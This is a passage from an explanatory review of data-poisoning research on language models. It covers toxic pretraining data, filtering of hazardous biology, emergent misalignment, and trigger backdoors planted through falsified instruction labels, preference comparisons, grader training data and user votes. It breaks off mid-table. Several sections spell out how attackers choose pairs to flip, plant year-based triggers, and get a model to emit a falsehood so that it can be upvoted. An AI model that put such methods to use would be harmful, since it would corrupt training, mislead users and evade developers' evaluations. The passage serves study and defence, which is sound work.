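Developers commonly filter abusive text out of pretraining data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether this is wise. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same set of about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text plus increasing amounts of 4chan text, up to 25%. They trained two models for each mixture.

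The next step was to try several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which finds a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activations the other way while the model writes. The table compares clean models with those trained with 10% toxic data. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on prompts about demographic groups. A higher loss on ordinary web text means the treatment has damaged the model's general ability.

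| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preference pairs | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

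Without treatment, the model trained with toxic data was more toxic than the clean one, as expected. With every treatment in the table, it was less toxic. Even with weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it lost much less general ability. The lowest toxicity score, 2.6, came with a serious drawback, because loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which is an increase of about 84% in perplexity.

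Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how a model stores concepts. A network has fewer independent directions in its activations than concepts to represent, so concepts share directions, and rare ones seem to share most. If a model's training data contained little abuse, steering the model away from toxicity also steers it away from unrelated concepts. In a toy network with four dimensions and 12 patterns, a rare pattern overlapped less with the others as its share of the data grew. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations recognised toxic text slightly better after training with 4chan data, by about one percentage point on average.

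The benefit depends on the amount of toxic data. Steering worked best at about 10% and less well above that, although it still beat steering a model trained on clean data. Preference training did best at 10% or 15%, depending on the test. With training on example answers, toxic data lowered the toxicity score by at most 2.2 points on either test. A developer who releases the model without post-training gets only the increase in toxicity. The models were also very small, so the best share for a large commercial model could be quite different.

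Toxic training data did not protect against jailbreaks, inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. An automated attack succeeded on 80% of harmful requests with the clean model and 82% with the model trained on toxic data. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%, but with only 200 requests, the difference between them could be due to chance.

These results are discouraging for an attacker. Ten per cent of even this small training set is about two billion tokens, far more than most outsiders could plant, and the developer might end up with a model that is easier to control. Li and colleagues didn't test doses between zero and 5%, the range an attacker could realistically reach.

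### Removing hazardous knowledge

Filtering out hazardous biology does seem to work. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text that could help somebody develop biological weapons. For safety, they tested the models' knowledge with questions related to such weapons but harmless in themselves.

The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, or 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining. A more selective version sent these documents to a classifier trained on expert-labelled examples. In the final part of pretraining, this reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

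The filtered models did no better than chance when the researchers compared the probabilities of different answers without showing the models a list of options. Removing the text did not appear to reduce their general abilities. The filtered models also substantially resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the missing material, while earlier safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text undid one such safeguard but had no effect on the filtered models.

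This makes it hard for a malicious contributor to teach a model dangerous knowledge. The 305 million tokens are about 700 times the number that planted a gibberish backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, although the comparison is rough because one experiment used fine-tuning and the other pretraining. The contributor would also need expert material. However, the filtered models could use a passage with the answer as well as the unfiltered one if it was in the prompt, so a chatbot that searches the web could find what its training left out.

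O'Brien and colleagues also tried poisoning their own models as a safeguard. They had a language model rewrite 24,453 biology documents to contain errors, then mixed them into the final part of pretraining, hoping that false beliefs would prevent the models from learning true ones. Instead, further training on the false documents often improved the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it familiarised them with the vocabulary. The researchers suspect that the documents contradicted each other because they were written one at a time, and so taught no coherent belief. This is compatible with the medical results, because Alber and colleagues only needed their models to make more errors of any kind, which is easier than replacing a body of correct knowledge with a particular false one.

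### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Harmful fine-tuning examples affect a model's behavior most widely. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to open questions about power and social views. This phenomenon, known as emergent misalignment, differs from a jailbreak because the affected model may still refuse a directly harmful request while behaving worse elsewhere. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews the 2025 work and the experiments that followed.

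In 2025, other researchers got the same effect without insecure code, by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It appeared in three families of open models (Qwen, Llama and Gemma). A single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest change that fine-tuning can make, was enough to produce it. The adapter adds the product of two lists of numbers to a matrix of weights, instead of adjusting every weight separately. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, that means training 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

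The effect is broad but uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before the harmful fine-tuning could partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. They also looked for a training schedule that taught the narrow task equally well without the broad harm, but found no strong example. Another group limited the spread by adding a penalty for drifting from the original model, but a developer has to suspect a problem before adding such a penalty.

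These experiments used datasets devoted to one kind of harmful example, so they show what can happen when someone controls the fine-tuning data, as a dataset publisher might. A contributor who slips a few bad answers into a large collection of good ones has much less control, and the harmful behavior may spread far less.

### Recognising text and producing it by default

A simplified formula helps to reconcile these results. Suppose that a model treats its input as the beginning of some kind of text k, such as forum abuse, a medical article or a helpful answer. The probability of the next token w after the text y is then

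P(w | y) = Σₖ P(k | y) · P(w | y, k)

The first factor is the probability the model assigns to each kind of text in this situation, and the second is what it has learned about how that kind continues. Real networks don't fully separate the two, and nobody has tested the formula on these experiments.

Training on text from 4chan improves a model's knowledge of abusive writing and helps it distinguish abuse from other writing. It also makes the model more likely to produce abuse by default, but later training can lower that probability, and this is easier when the model distinguishes the kinds of writing well. Fine-tuning on bad advice instead raises the probability that an assistant's answer is harmful. Since every question to a chatbot calls for an assistant's answer, the effect can spread to all subjects. Filtering out hazardous biology removes the knowledge itself, so changing how likely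 the model is to produce that kind of text can't restore it.

False medical articles are harder to counteract because they look like true ones. If the model can't distinguish them, post-training can't discourage one without the other, and the only remedy is enough accurate text on the same subject. The spread to untargeted topics suggests that models may also have learned a general tendency to write dubious medical articles.

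O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar distinction. They suspect that filtering keeps a model from learning precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not from developing tendencies such as toxicity, which require no particular knowledge. This would explain why other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak.

The stage of training probably also matters. Bad medical advice in fine-tuning made models worse on unrelated subjects, whereas the harm reported from pretraining spread to other medical topics. But harmful text made up at most 1% of the pretraining data and much more of the fine-tuning data, so the experiments don't show how much of the difference is due to the stage and how much to the share of harmful text.

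### Deliberate poison and ordinary bad text

The clean models in the medical experiments were trained on whatever misinformation was already in The Pile, so the 4.8% is an increase over models that had also learned some of it. TechSpot points out that even PubMed contains advice on treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

Defences, unlike training, have to distinguish planted text from honest mistakes, because an attacker can adapt. The word list used to filter hazardous biology lets about 92% of documents through without further checks, which gives poisoners a reason to avoid the listed words that ordinary authors don't have.

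Ordinary misinformation can still have a strong effect if it appears late in training. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with real Facebook posts claiming that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 of them over suspected arson. The researchers continued training a Qwen3.5 model on 256,000 tokens, about 4,500 of which came from 100 passages based on the posts. Other versions received corrected posts or neutral text.

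The models were then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, in prompts that didn't mention the false claim. After training on the misleading posts, 15 of 36 answers included the claim that there had been arrests for arson, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. The number for the misleading posts varied widely between training runs, from 2 to 8 out of 12. Most of the 15 answers came from prompts that didn't mention arson.

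The models often repeated the story without the figure of 183. When the researchers changed the number in the posts to the correct 24 but left the misleading wording about arrests, the models still repeated the misleading claim. A filter that checked only the numbers would have let those posts through.

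## Experiments with falsified labels and preference comparisons

Post-training labels affect a model more directly than planted web text does, because they determine which answers training makes more probable. They also belong to much smaller datasets, while planted web text is mixed with trillions of other tokens. In the best-known experiments, a hundred to a few thousand falsified labels changed a model's behaviour. But far fewer people can supply such labels than can publish text on the web, and several of the experiments give the attacker more control than most contributors have.

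### Two points where a label enters training

In instruction tuning, the label is the target answer to an instruction, such as one to decide whether a film review is positive. Training raises P, the probability the model assigns to the label, by reducing the loss, −ln P. If the model assigns 95% to "negative" and 5% to "positive", the loss is 0.05 when the label is "negative" and 3.0 when it is "positive".

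In preference tuning, a label records which of two answers someone chose, so a false label can only make training favour the worse of two existing answers. Someone other than the labeller may have written those answers.

Written out in full, the reward model's pairwise loss, −ln σ(a − b), is

L = −ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where x is the question, y⁺ the answer the annotator chose, y⁻ the other answer, and r the reward model's score. The language model then writes its own answers, and a method such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more probable while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point.

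Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Its loss is

L = −ln σ( β · [ ln( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − ln( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model currently gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before preference tuning. β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* how the DPO loss follows from the pairwise one. If the penalty for drifting from the original model has strength β, the ideal model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving for r gives β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its original one, plus a term that is the same for every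 answer to that question. The pairwise loss uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so this term cancels, leaving the DPO loss.

### What swapping one pair does

Suppose an annotator compares the true and the false answer about the Tarnwick water filter. The table shows the loss for an honest label and a swapped one, and the strength of each label's pull on the gap between the two answers' scores. A positive pull favours the true answer.

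| Lead of the true answer | Loss, honest label | Loss, swapped label | Pull, honest label | Pull, swapped label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.69 | 0.69 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 points | 0.13 | 2.13 | +0.12 | −0.88 |
| 4 points | 0.02 | 4.02 | +0.02 | −0.98 |

In every row, swapping the label changes the pull by exactly one.

For DPO, suppose both answers have 200 tokens, β is 0.1, and honest training has made each token of the true answer 5% more probable and each token of the false one 5% less probable. The expression in square brackets is then 200 × ln 1.05 − 200 × ln 0.95, or about 20, and multiplying by β gives 2. The losses are therefore the same as in the middle row, 0.13 and 2.13. The pulls on the log-probabilities are a tenth as large as in that row, and swapping the label changes them by β, or 0.1.

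In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study log-linear models, which are much simpler than chatbots. They prove that swapping a preference label in these models shifts the gradient by the same amount throughout training, equal to β times the difference between the two answers' features. In a neural network, the shift generally changes as the weights change.

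### Wrong and correct labels in instruction tuning

The early experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now old and small. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 770 million to 11 billion weights on ten tasks, half about sentiment and half about toxic comments. To make the models judge any text as positive if it mentioned a certain film character, they spread 100 poisoned examples over five of the tasks. Each task had about 500 examples, so roughly 2% of the training data was poisoned.

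They then inserted the character's name into negative texts from 13 tasks that the models had not seen in training. When the poison consisted of negative texts labeled "positive", a model with 3 billion weights misjudged 92.8% of the test texts. When it consisted of correctly labeled positive texts, the rate was 55.6%, and it rose to 71.6% with 200 examples and 77.6% with 400. The models' accuracy on ordinary texts did not change.

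The researchers chose the poisoned texts with the help of a simple word-counting model. Such a model adds up a weight for every word to get a score s, and a text with the label "positive" pulls the weight of the character's name upwards by

n / (1 + eˢ)

where n is the number of times the name occurs. For a text with two mentions and a very negative score of −3, the pull is 1.9. For a clearly positive text with a score of 3, it is 0.1. Correct labels are therefore most useful to an attacker on texts that are only just positive, where s is near zero and the pull is about 1. This fits the finding that correct labels worked, but less well than wrong ones.

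Selecting the texts in this way mainly helped the attack spread across types of task. In a separate comparison that used wrong labels, random texts misled the models more often than selected texts on sentiment tasks (83.8% against 69.2%) but much less often on toxicity tasks (37.7% against 70.7%).

Wan and colleagues also tried to make a model fail at any task when the trigger appeared, using a collection of 756 training tasks. The number of tasks poisoned mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. With 756 poisoned examples in only two tasks, the trigger lowered scores on unseen tasks by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points for a clean model. With five poisoned examples in each of many tasks, the drop was 38.8 points. This attack worked somewhat less well on larger models, although the sentiment attack had worked better on them.

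### Annotators who reward harmful answers

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a malicious annotator who wants a chatbot to obey any harmful request that contains a secret trigger. The annotator writes harmful requests, adds the trigger, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. To simulate this, the researchers added the trigger to some of the requests in 42,537 harmlessness comparisons published by Anthropic and swapped the corresponding labels.

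The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion weights gave the higher score to the answer the original annotator preferred.

| Poison rate | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (about 212 pairs) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

The clean reward model disagreed with the annotators on about 27% of pairs, so a model that made the opposite judgement on every pair would agree with them on about 27%. At a poison rate of 0.5%, the trigger therefore caused about two thirds of the drop in accuracy that a complete reversal would cause, and at 10% it caused nearly all of it. Measuring accuracy without the trigger did not reveal the poisoning. A reward model with 13 billion weights behaved similarly.

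The final chatbot was harder to poison than the reward model. After training with PPO, it obeyed harmful requests containing the trigger only if at least 5% of the comparisons (about 2,100 pairs) were poisoned, which is ten times the rate that did most of the damage to the reward model. Chatbots with 7 and 13 billion weights became vulnerable at about the same rate.

### Why the chatbot needed more poison

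The attacker's labels directly affect the reward model, but they affect the chatbot only through the scores that the reward model gives its answers. During PPO, the chatbot writes these answers itself, and the attacker neither chooses nor labels them. If the chatbot hardly ever writes a harmful answer, even a thoroughly poisoned reward model has few harmful answers to score highly.

A higher poison rate also puts more requests with the trigger into the PPO stage, because the researchers reused the same requests there. At a rate of 0.5%, only one request in 200 contained the trigger, so the chatbot had few chances to learn that harmful answers to such requests scored well. The number of these requests may matter more than the reward model's accuracy, which barely changed between poison rates of 4% and 5%, even though only the higher rate produced a working backdoor. The reward model also became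 more confident in its reversed judgements as the poison rate rose.

Rando and Tramèr suggest another explanation, though they did not test it separately. Annotators often disagree about which answer is less harmful, so a method that works at all with such data has to tolerate some wrong labels.

A poison rate of 3% was enough to create a backdoor in two variations of the experiment. The first ran PPO twice over the data, which produced a weaker backdoor than a single run at 5%. The double run used slightly more poisoned requests, counting repeats, so the researchers conclude that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned requests. However, the chatbot may learn less from repeated requests than from new ones, which weakens this conclusion. The second variation poisoned only requests about murder. The backdoor worked well on that topic but spread little to others.

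Training on the poisoned example answers alone, without a reward model, did not produce a backdoor that worked on unfamiliar topics. However, Souly and colleagues later planted a similar backdoor in newer models using example answers alone.

### Promoting a name in every conversation

An attack that needs no trigger is more useful to a seller. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (*Best-of-Venom*, 2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen company, organisation or group, favourably or unfavourably, whatever the user asked. They had a language model rewrite good answers to include the name. In most of the poisoned pairs, they marked a rewritten answer as better than an ordinary poor one. In others, they marked the kind of mention the attacker wanted as better than the opposite kind, so that the reward model would learn to prefer it.

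They added 3,500 poisoned pairs to a collection of 349,000 based on Reddit votes, and 2,000 to a collection of 44,000 from Anthropic. The resulting reward models preferred the attacker's answers even to those people had originally chosen. When trained on Anthropic's data poisoned with favourable mentions, they did so in 95.2% of comparisons, compared with 30.5% for the clean model.

The researchers then trained a language model with 11 billion weights in three rounds. In each round, it wrote 32 answers to every question, the reward model selected the best, and the language model trained on the selected answers. The attack counted as a success if the wanted mentions became more common and appeared in at least 10% of the top-scoring answers after the last round. It succeeded in 18 of 24 cases. In ten of the twelve attempts at favourable mentions, the name appeared in at least 95% of those answers.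 Negative publicity was harder to plant, and in five cases the wanted mentions stayed at 3% or less.

Such complete success would also reveal the attack, because users would notice a chatbot that mentions the same soft drink whatever they ask. The researchers leave open whether an attacker could limit the mentions to relevant questions.

The language model had also trained on the poisoned answers before the first round, which affected the results. Every attack succeeded when the model initially produced the mention the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its answers. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 32 answers contains the mention is about 83%. If the initial rate were 0.1%, the chance would be 3%, and the reward model would rarely have such an answer to select. When the researchers scored the poisoned model's answers with a clean reward model, the reward model seldom picked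 the attacker's answers until most of the 32 contained the name. An attacker with a little-known product may therefore need to poison both the example answers and the comparisons.

### Poison rate, model size and loss

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 open models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, all trained with DPO. In one attack, 3% of the comparisons contained a trigger and a preferred answer that mentioned a name such as Tesla. In the other, 5% contained a trigger and swapped labels, to make the model less helpful, truthful or honest, or worse at following instructions.

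Vulnerability varied widely between models. Averaged over four names, the trigger raised the frequency of mentions by 81.9 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14b but by only 0.7 points in Yi-1.5-9b. Larger models were not consistently more or less vulnerable. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion weights, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Llama 2 family, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion weights to 12 at 13 billion.

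The choice of trigger makes these comparisons less reliable. The main tests used one ordinary short sentence, which raised mentions of Tesla in Llama-3-8b by 5.6 points. Two other triggers that looked out of place in a conversation raised mentions by more than 90 points. A model that seems resistant in the main tests may just not have learned that trigger.

The researchers also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted equations in which the logarithm of the name's frequency rises in a straight line with the poison rate. For Tesla in Qwen-1.5-14b, the equation is

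ln f = 153.99 r − 7.36

where f is the frequency and r the poison rate. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially, but the equation implies nearly the opposite. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.7, while a rate of 0.1% raises it by only 17%, starting from 0.06%. The equation is also a rough fit. At 3%, it gives a frequency of about 6%, whereas the main test measured an increase of 65 points, and at 5% it gives more than 100%.

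The researchers trained Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on the same poisoned data in five ways to compare loss functions. The table shows how much the trigger lowered answer quality, on a 100-point scale, and how much answers without the trigger differed from a clean model's.

| Loss | Helpfulness lost with trigger | Harmlessness lost with trigger | Average loss with trigger | Average change without trigger |
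|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 15.9 | 22.7 | 11.6 |
| rDPO | 37.7 | 19.4 | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| SimPO | 32.9 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 4.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.3 | 19.6 | 28.4 | 4.6 |

The trigger had the least effect on the model trained with IPO. IPO's loss targets a fixed gap between the two answers, while DPO's keeps rewarding wider gaps. The researchers suspect that the fixed target stops the model from fitting individual pairs too closely. But the IPO model also differed most from its clean version when the trigger was absent, so some of the damage may have shifted to ordinary conversations. The other variants, including rDPO, which was designed for noisy labels, did only slightly better than DPO.

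Another test used the current year as the trigger. The poisoned comparisons mentioned 2024 or 2025, and the clean ones mentioned 2022 or 2023. After training, Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 28 when the request mentioned 2026, a year that appeared nowhere in the data. An attacker could use such a rule to make a model deteriorate after its release.

### DPO compared with reward-model training

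DPO removes the intermediate step that seemed to protect the chatbot in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes models easier to poison, using the same comparisons from Anthropic and three models with about 7 billion weights each. When the pairs to poison were chosen at random, an attack on DPO had to poison 4% to 5% of the data, about the same as for PPO.

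The attack needed far fewer pairs when the researchers selected which ones to falsify. They first trained a model on the clean data, ranked the pairs by how strongly it preferred the better answer, and swapped the preference labels on the top-ranked pairs. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned Llama 2 model's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the average was 3.42 with 0.5% of the pairs chosen this way, against 2.26 with 0.5% chosen at random and 2.93 with 5% chosen at random.

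The headline figure of 0.5% depends on the number of training passes, the measure of harm and the model. After two passes, the chosen pairs had almost no advantage at that rate (2.09 against 1.99). When a separate reward model rated the same answers, its scores showed less harm from 0.5% chosen pairs than from 4% random ones after five passes. Mistral, another of the models, showed a large effect only at 1%.

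Yang and colleagues' result may explain why choosing pairs helps. Swapping a label shifts the gradient in proportion to the difference between the two answers, and the answers probably differ most in harmfulness in the pairs on which a clean model has the highest confidence. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, choosing pairs in a similar way had no clear benefit against the reward models.

Lower values of β made the DPO models easier to poison. Yang and colleagues note that a lower β weakens the effect of each swapped label, but it also weakens the effect of correct labels and lets the model move further from its starting point. If nine out of ten labels for a pair are false, the gap in the DPO loss settles at 2.2 in favour of the false answer. To reach that gap, the log-probabilities have to shift by 4.4 when β is 0.5 and by 22 when β is 0.1.

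Without a trigger, even deliberately chosen pairs had to make up 25% of the data, which had about the same effect as 50% chosen at random. The attack in *Best-of-Venom* also used no trigger but needed less than 5%, probably because less of the honest data counteracted it. Every honest comparison in a harmlessness dataset trains the model to avoid harmful answers, while hardly any train it to avoid mentioning a particular soft drink.

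### The fewest labels an attacker can change

More recent work focuses on attackers who can change labels but not questions or answers. Kusaka and colleagues call this arguably the most realistic case, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes it as practical because the attacker doesn't have to add many new pairs. Baumgärtner and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Wang and colleagues taught a model to write longer answers by swapping selected labels.

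Kusaka and colleagues show that an attacker can often reach the same result with fewer changes. For example, if a reward model scores answers only on length and politeness, training it on thousands of pairs depends on just two totals, one for each feature. An attacker who planned to swap the labels on many pairs of nearly identical answers can instead swap them on a few pairs of very different answers, as long as both totals come out the same. The saving is greatest when the dataset is large compared with the number of features. In the theory, the attacker can adjust the probability of each label, but a real label must mark one answer or the other as preferred.

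Yang and colleagues give a lower limit for log-linear DPO. To make training end at exactly the weights the attacker wants, the number of swapped labels must be at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

where ‖g‖ is the length of the clean data's gradient at those weights, a measure of how strongly the honest labels pull the model away from them. This gradient is mostly a sum over all the pairs, so doubling the dataset with similar pairs roughly doubles the minimum. For attackers who want to change a model's general behaviour, the poison rate should therefore matter more than the poison count. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues, in which the number of poisoned pairs that an attacker has to add grows in proportion to the original dataset.

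A trigger could be an exception, because honest pairs that lack the trigger don't counteract its effect. The preference experiments described here don't settle this, because none of them held the number of poisoned pairs fixed while increasing the clean data, as Souly and colleagues did for fine-tuning.

### Answers that other models grade

When a language model grades answers in place of annotators, an attacker can try to poison the labelled data it is trained on. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1% of a grader's training data with a one-token trigger, and answers containing the trigger received three times their legitimate score. With 10% poisoned, graders meant to detect toxic prompts classified 89% of them as harmless.

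In these experiments, the attacker controls both the grader's training data and the model being graded, so the attacker can always put the trigger in the model's answers. The experiments cover only evaluation, so they don't show what a chatbot would learn from a poisoned grader's scores. *Best-of-Venom* suggests that the chatbot would have to produce the trigger fairly often on its own before the grader could reinforce it.

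### Who controls both the answers and the label

The experiments differ in what they let the attacker control, and few real contributors control everything.

| Experiment | What the attacker controls | Contributors who come closest |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Text and target answer | People who submit tasks to open collections, dataset publishers |
| Rando and Tramèr | Question and label | Annotators who write their own questions |
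| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Both answers and label | Dataset publishers |
| Fu and colleagues, names | Trigger, preferred answer and label | Dataset publishers |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Trigger, label and choice among all the pairs | Dataset publishers |
| Kusaka and colleagues, Yang and colleagues | Label and choice among all the pairs | Annotators who have somehow obtained the whole dataset |

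Dataset publishers meet the conditions in nearly every row of the table, because they see all the data, can rewrite any answer and can train a clean model to find the most useful pairs. The attacks with the lowest poison rates are therefore realistic mainly when a developer downloads comparisons from a source that nobody has checked. A wider group of people could poison instruction-tuning data. The collection that Wan and colleagues used had invited anyone to submit tasks with answers. In the public ChatGPT conversations in *Alignment Pretraining*, ChatGPT wrote the answers, so a malicious user could influence them only through the way they asked their questions.

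Paid annotators usually judge answers that a model has written. In Anthropic's project, the same person wrote the request and compared the answers, so Rando and Tramèr could assume that an annotator was able to insert a trigger. They point out that a developer could give these jobs to different people. An annotator who only compares answers can't add a trigger, so the 25% and 50% that Pathmanathan and colleagues found without a trigger are the relevant figures for making a model generally harmful.

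Suppose 100 annotators label equal numbers of pairs and nobody checks their work. An attack at the 5% rate needs five of them to conspire and falsify every label they give. An attack without a trigger needs 25 conspirators if they can choose their pairs, or 50 if they can't. Careless or fraudulent annotators also produce wrong labels, but not all in the same direction. Fewer conspirators might be enough to promote the Tarnwick, but only if the developer sent them questions about water filters. Chatbot users can ask those questions themselves, but they can only vote on the answers.

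## Experiments with users' votes on chatbot answers

Users who vote on a chatbot's answers usually see one answer at a time, so they approve or disapprove of it instead of comparing it with another. In 2025, researchers at MIT used simulated votes to test whether such a user could plant false claims in a model. The same year, Meta trained a chatbot on real users' reactions. The chatbot learned habits from them that its developers didn't want, even though nobody had set out to attack it.

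### How a single vote becomes training data

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that only 1% to 3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages in Meta's chatbot received a love reaction (a heart). An attacker can vote far more often, and one who puts a heart on 100 answers supplies about as many love reactions as ordinary users do in 100,000 messages.

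*Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment that failed because there were too few votes. The researchers collected 46,061 exchanges between people and small chatbots that are now long out of date. A chatbot trained on the users' votes received no more upvotes than chatbots trained on other signals, such as laughter in users' replies. The researchers had removed profanity from the data so that chatbots wouldn't learn abusive users' habits. But that filter checked only the text, so it would have missed a dishonest vote on a polite conversation.

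With enough data, a reward model can learn almost as much from votes on single answers as from comparisons. Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on whole pairs.

Developers can also train the language model on votes directly, without a reward model. The best-known method is Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), introduced by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, and Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* makes it available in a public software library. In the notation used above for DPO, and leaving out some optional weights, the loss for one vote is

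L = 1 − σ( f · β · [ ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) − z₀ ] )

where f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The new term, z₀, measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point in general. Kahneman and Tversky were psychologists who found that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point, and z₀ serves as that point. A thumbs-up therefore rewards the model for making this answer more probable by more than its general drift.

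If u is β times the expression in square brackets, a vote pulls on the answer's log-probability with a strength of β · σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)). At the start of training, u is zero for every answer, so every vote has the greatest possible pull, 0.25β. If honest votes have already pushed a false answer down to u = −2, a dishonest thumbs-up has a pull of only 0.10β, and at u = −4 it has 0.02β. In DPO, by contrast, a swapped label pulls harder the more it contradicts what the model has learned. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider KTO's fading pull an advantage with noisy feedback, because an example that strongly contradicts the model may be mislabelled. They acknowledge that KTO may also ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn.

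When votes conflict, KTO behaves much like a majority vote. Suppose 60 users disapprove of an answer and 40 approve of it. With z₀ held fixed, the total loss is

60 · σ(u) + 40 · (1 − σ(u)) = 40 + 20 · σ(u)

which is lowest when u is as negative as possible. Training therefore keeps pushing the answer down, as it would if only the 20 extra opponents had voted. The pairwise loss would instead settle at a gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.4 points. Forty attackers against 60 honest voters would achieve nothing in the end under KTO, but 61 would reverse the result. On a question as rare as one about the Tarnwick water filter, two or three hired accounts could be the majority.

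Ethayarajh and colleagues also recommend giving more weight to the rarer kind of vote. If there is one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, each thumbs-up should count 10 to 15 times as much as a thumbs-down. With this weighting, a model with 7 billion parameters still did better than its DPO counterpart after the researchers discarded 90% of the approved answers. The weighting helps developers who have few votes, but it also multiplies the influence of an attacker who casts the rarer kind.

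### Why the model must already give the answer

A vote can only reinforce an answer that the model has given. Suppose the model gives the false answer to a certain question with probability p. The attacker gets to approve that answer in a share p of attempts. Each approval shifts the odds in favour of the false answer in proportion to 1 − p, because a model that nearly always gives an answer has little left to learn about it. The average effect of one attempt is therefore proportional to

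p · (1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. An attacker therefore gains little by asking a question that the model almost always answers truthfully, or by ordering it to repeat a false sentence. The most effective question is one that the model answers wrongly about half the time. Voting down the true answer has the same average effect as voting up the false one, so an attacker who does both gets twice the effect from each attempt.

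In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a way to produce such questions for almost any claim. The attacker gives the model a true and a false answer, asks it to choose one at random, and approves the false one when it comes up. GPT-5, one of the leading models of 2025, gave the false answer in 43% of attempts. Among open models with 7 billion weights, Qwen 2.5 did so in 47% of attempts and Zephyr in 68%. At these rates, each attempt has at least 87% of the greatest possible effect.

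In most experiments on preference data, the attacker writes the answer. The attacker in this scenario does not, but the difference is smaller than it sounds because the attacker still writes the sentence that the model copies.

### Planting claims with votes

Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr with KTO on 200 poisoned votes and 1,800 examples of ordinary feedback from a public dataset. They first tried to teach the model about two imaginary animals. The table shows how often the trained model chose the false statement over a true one and how often it stated the falsehood when asked an open question.

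| Source of the 200 poisoned examples | False choice, two options | Falsehood in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5% | – |
| Question and false answer written straight into the data | 97% | 93% |
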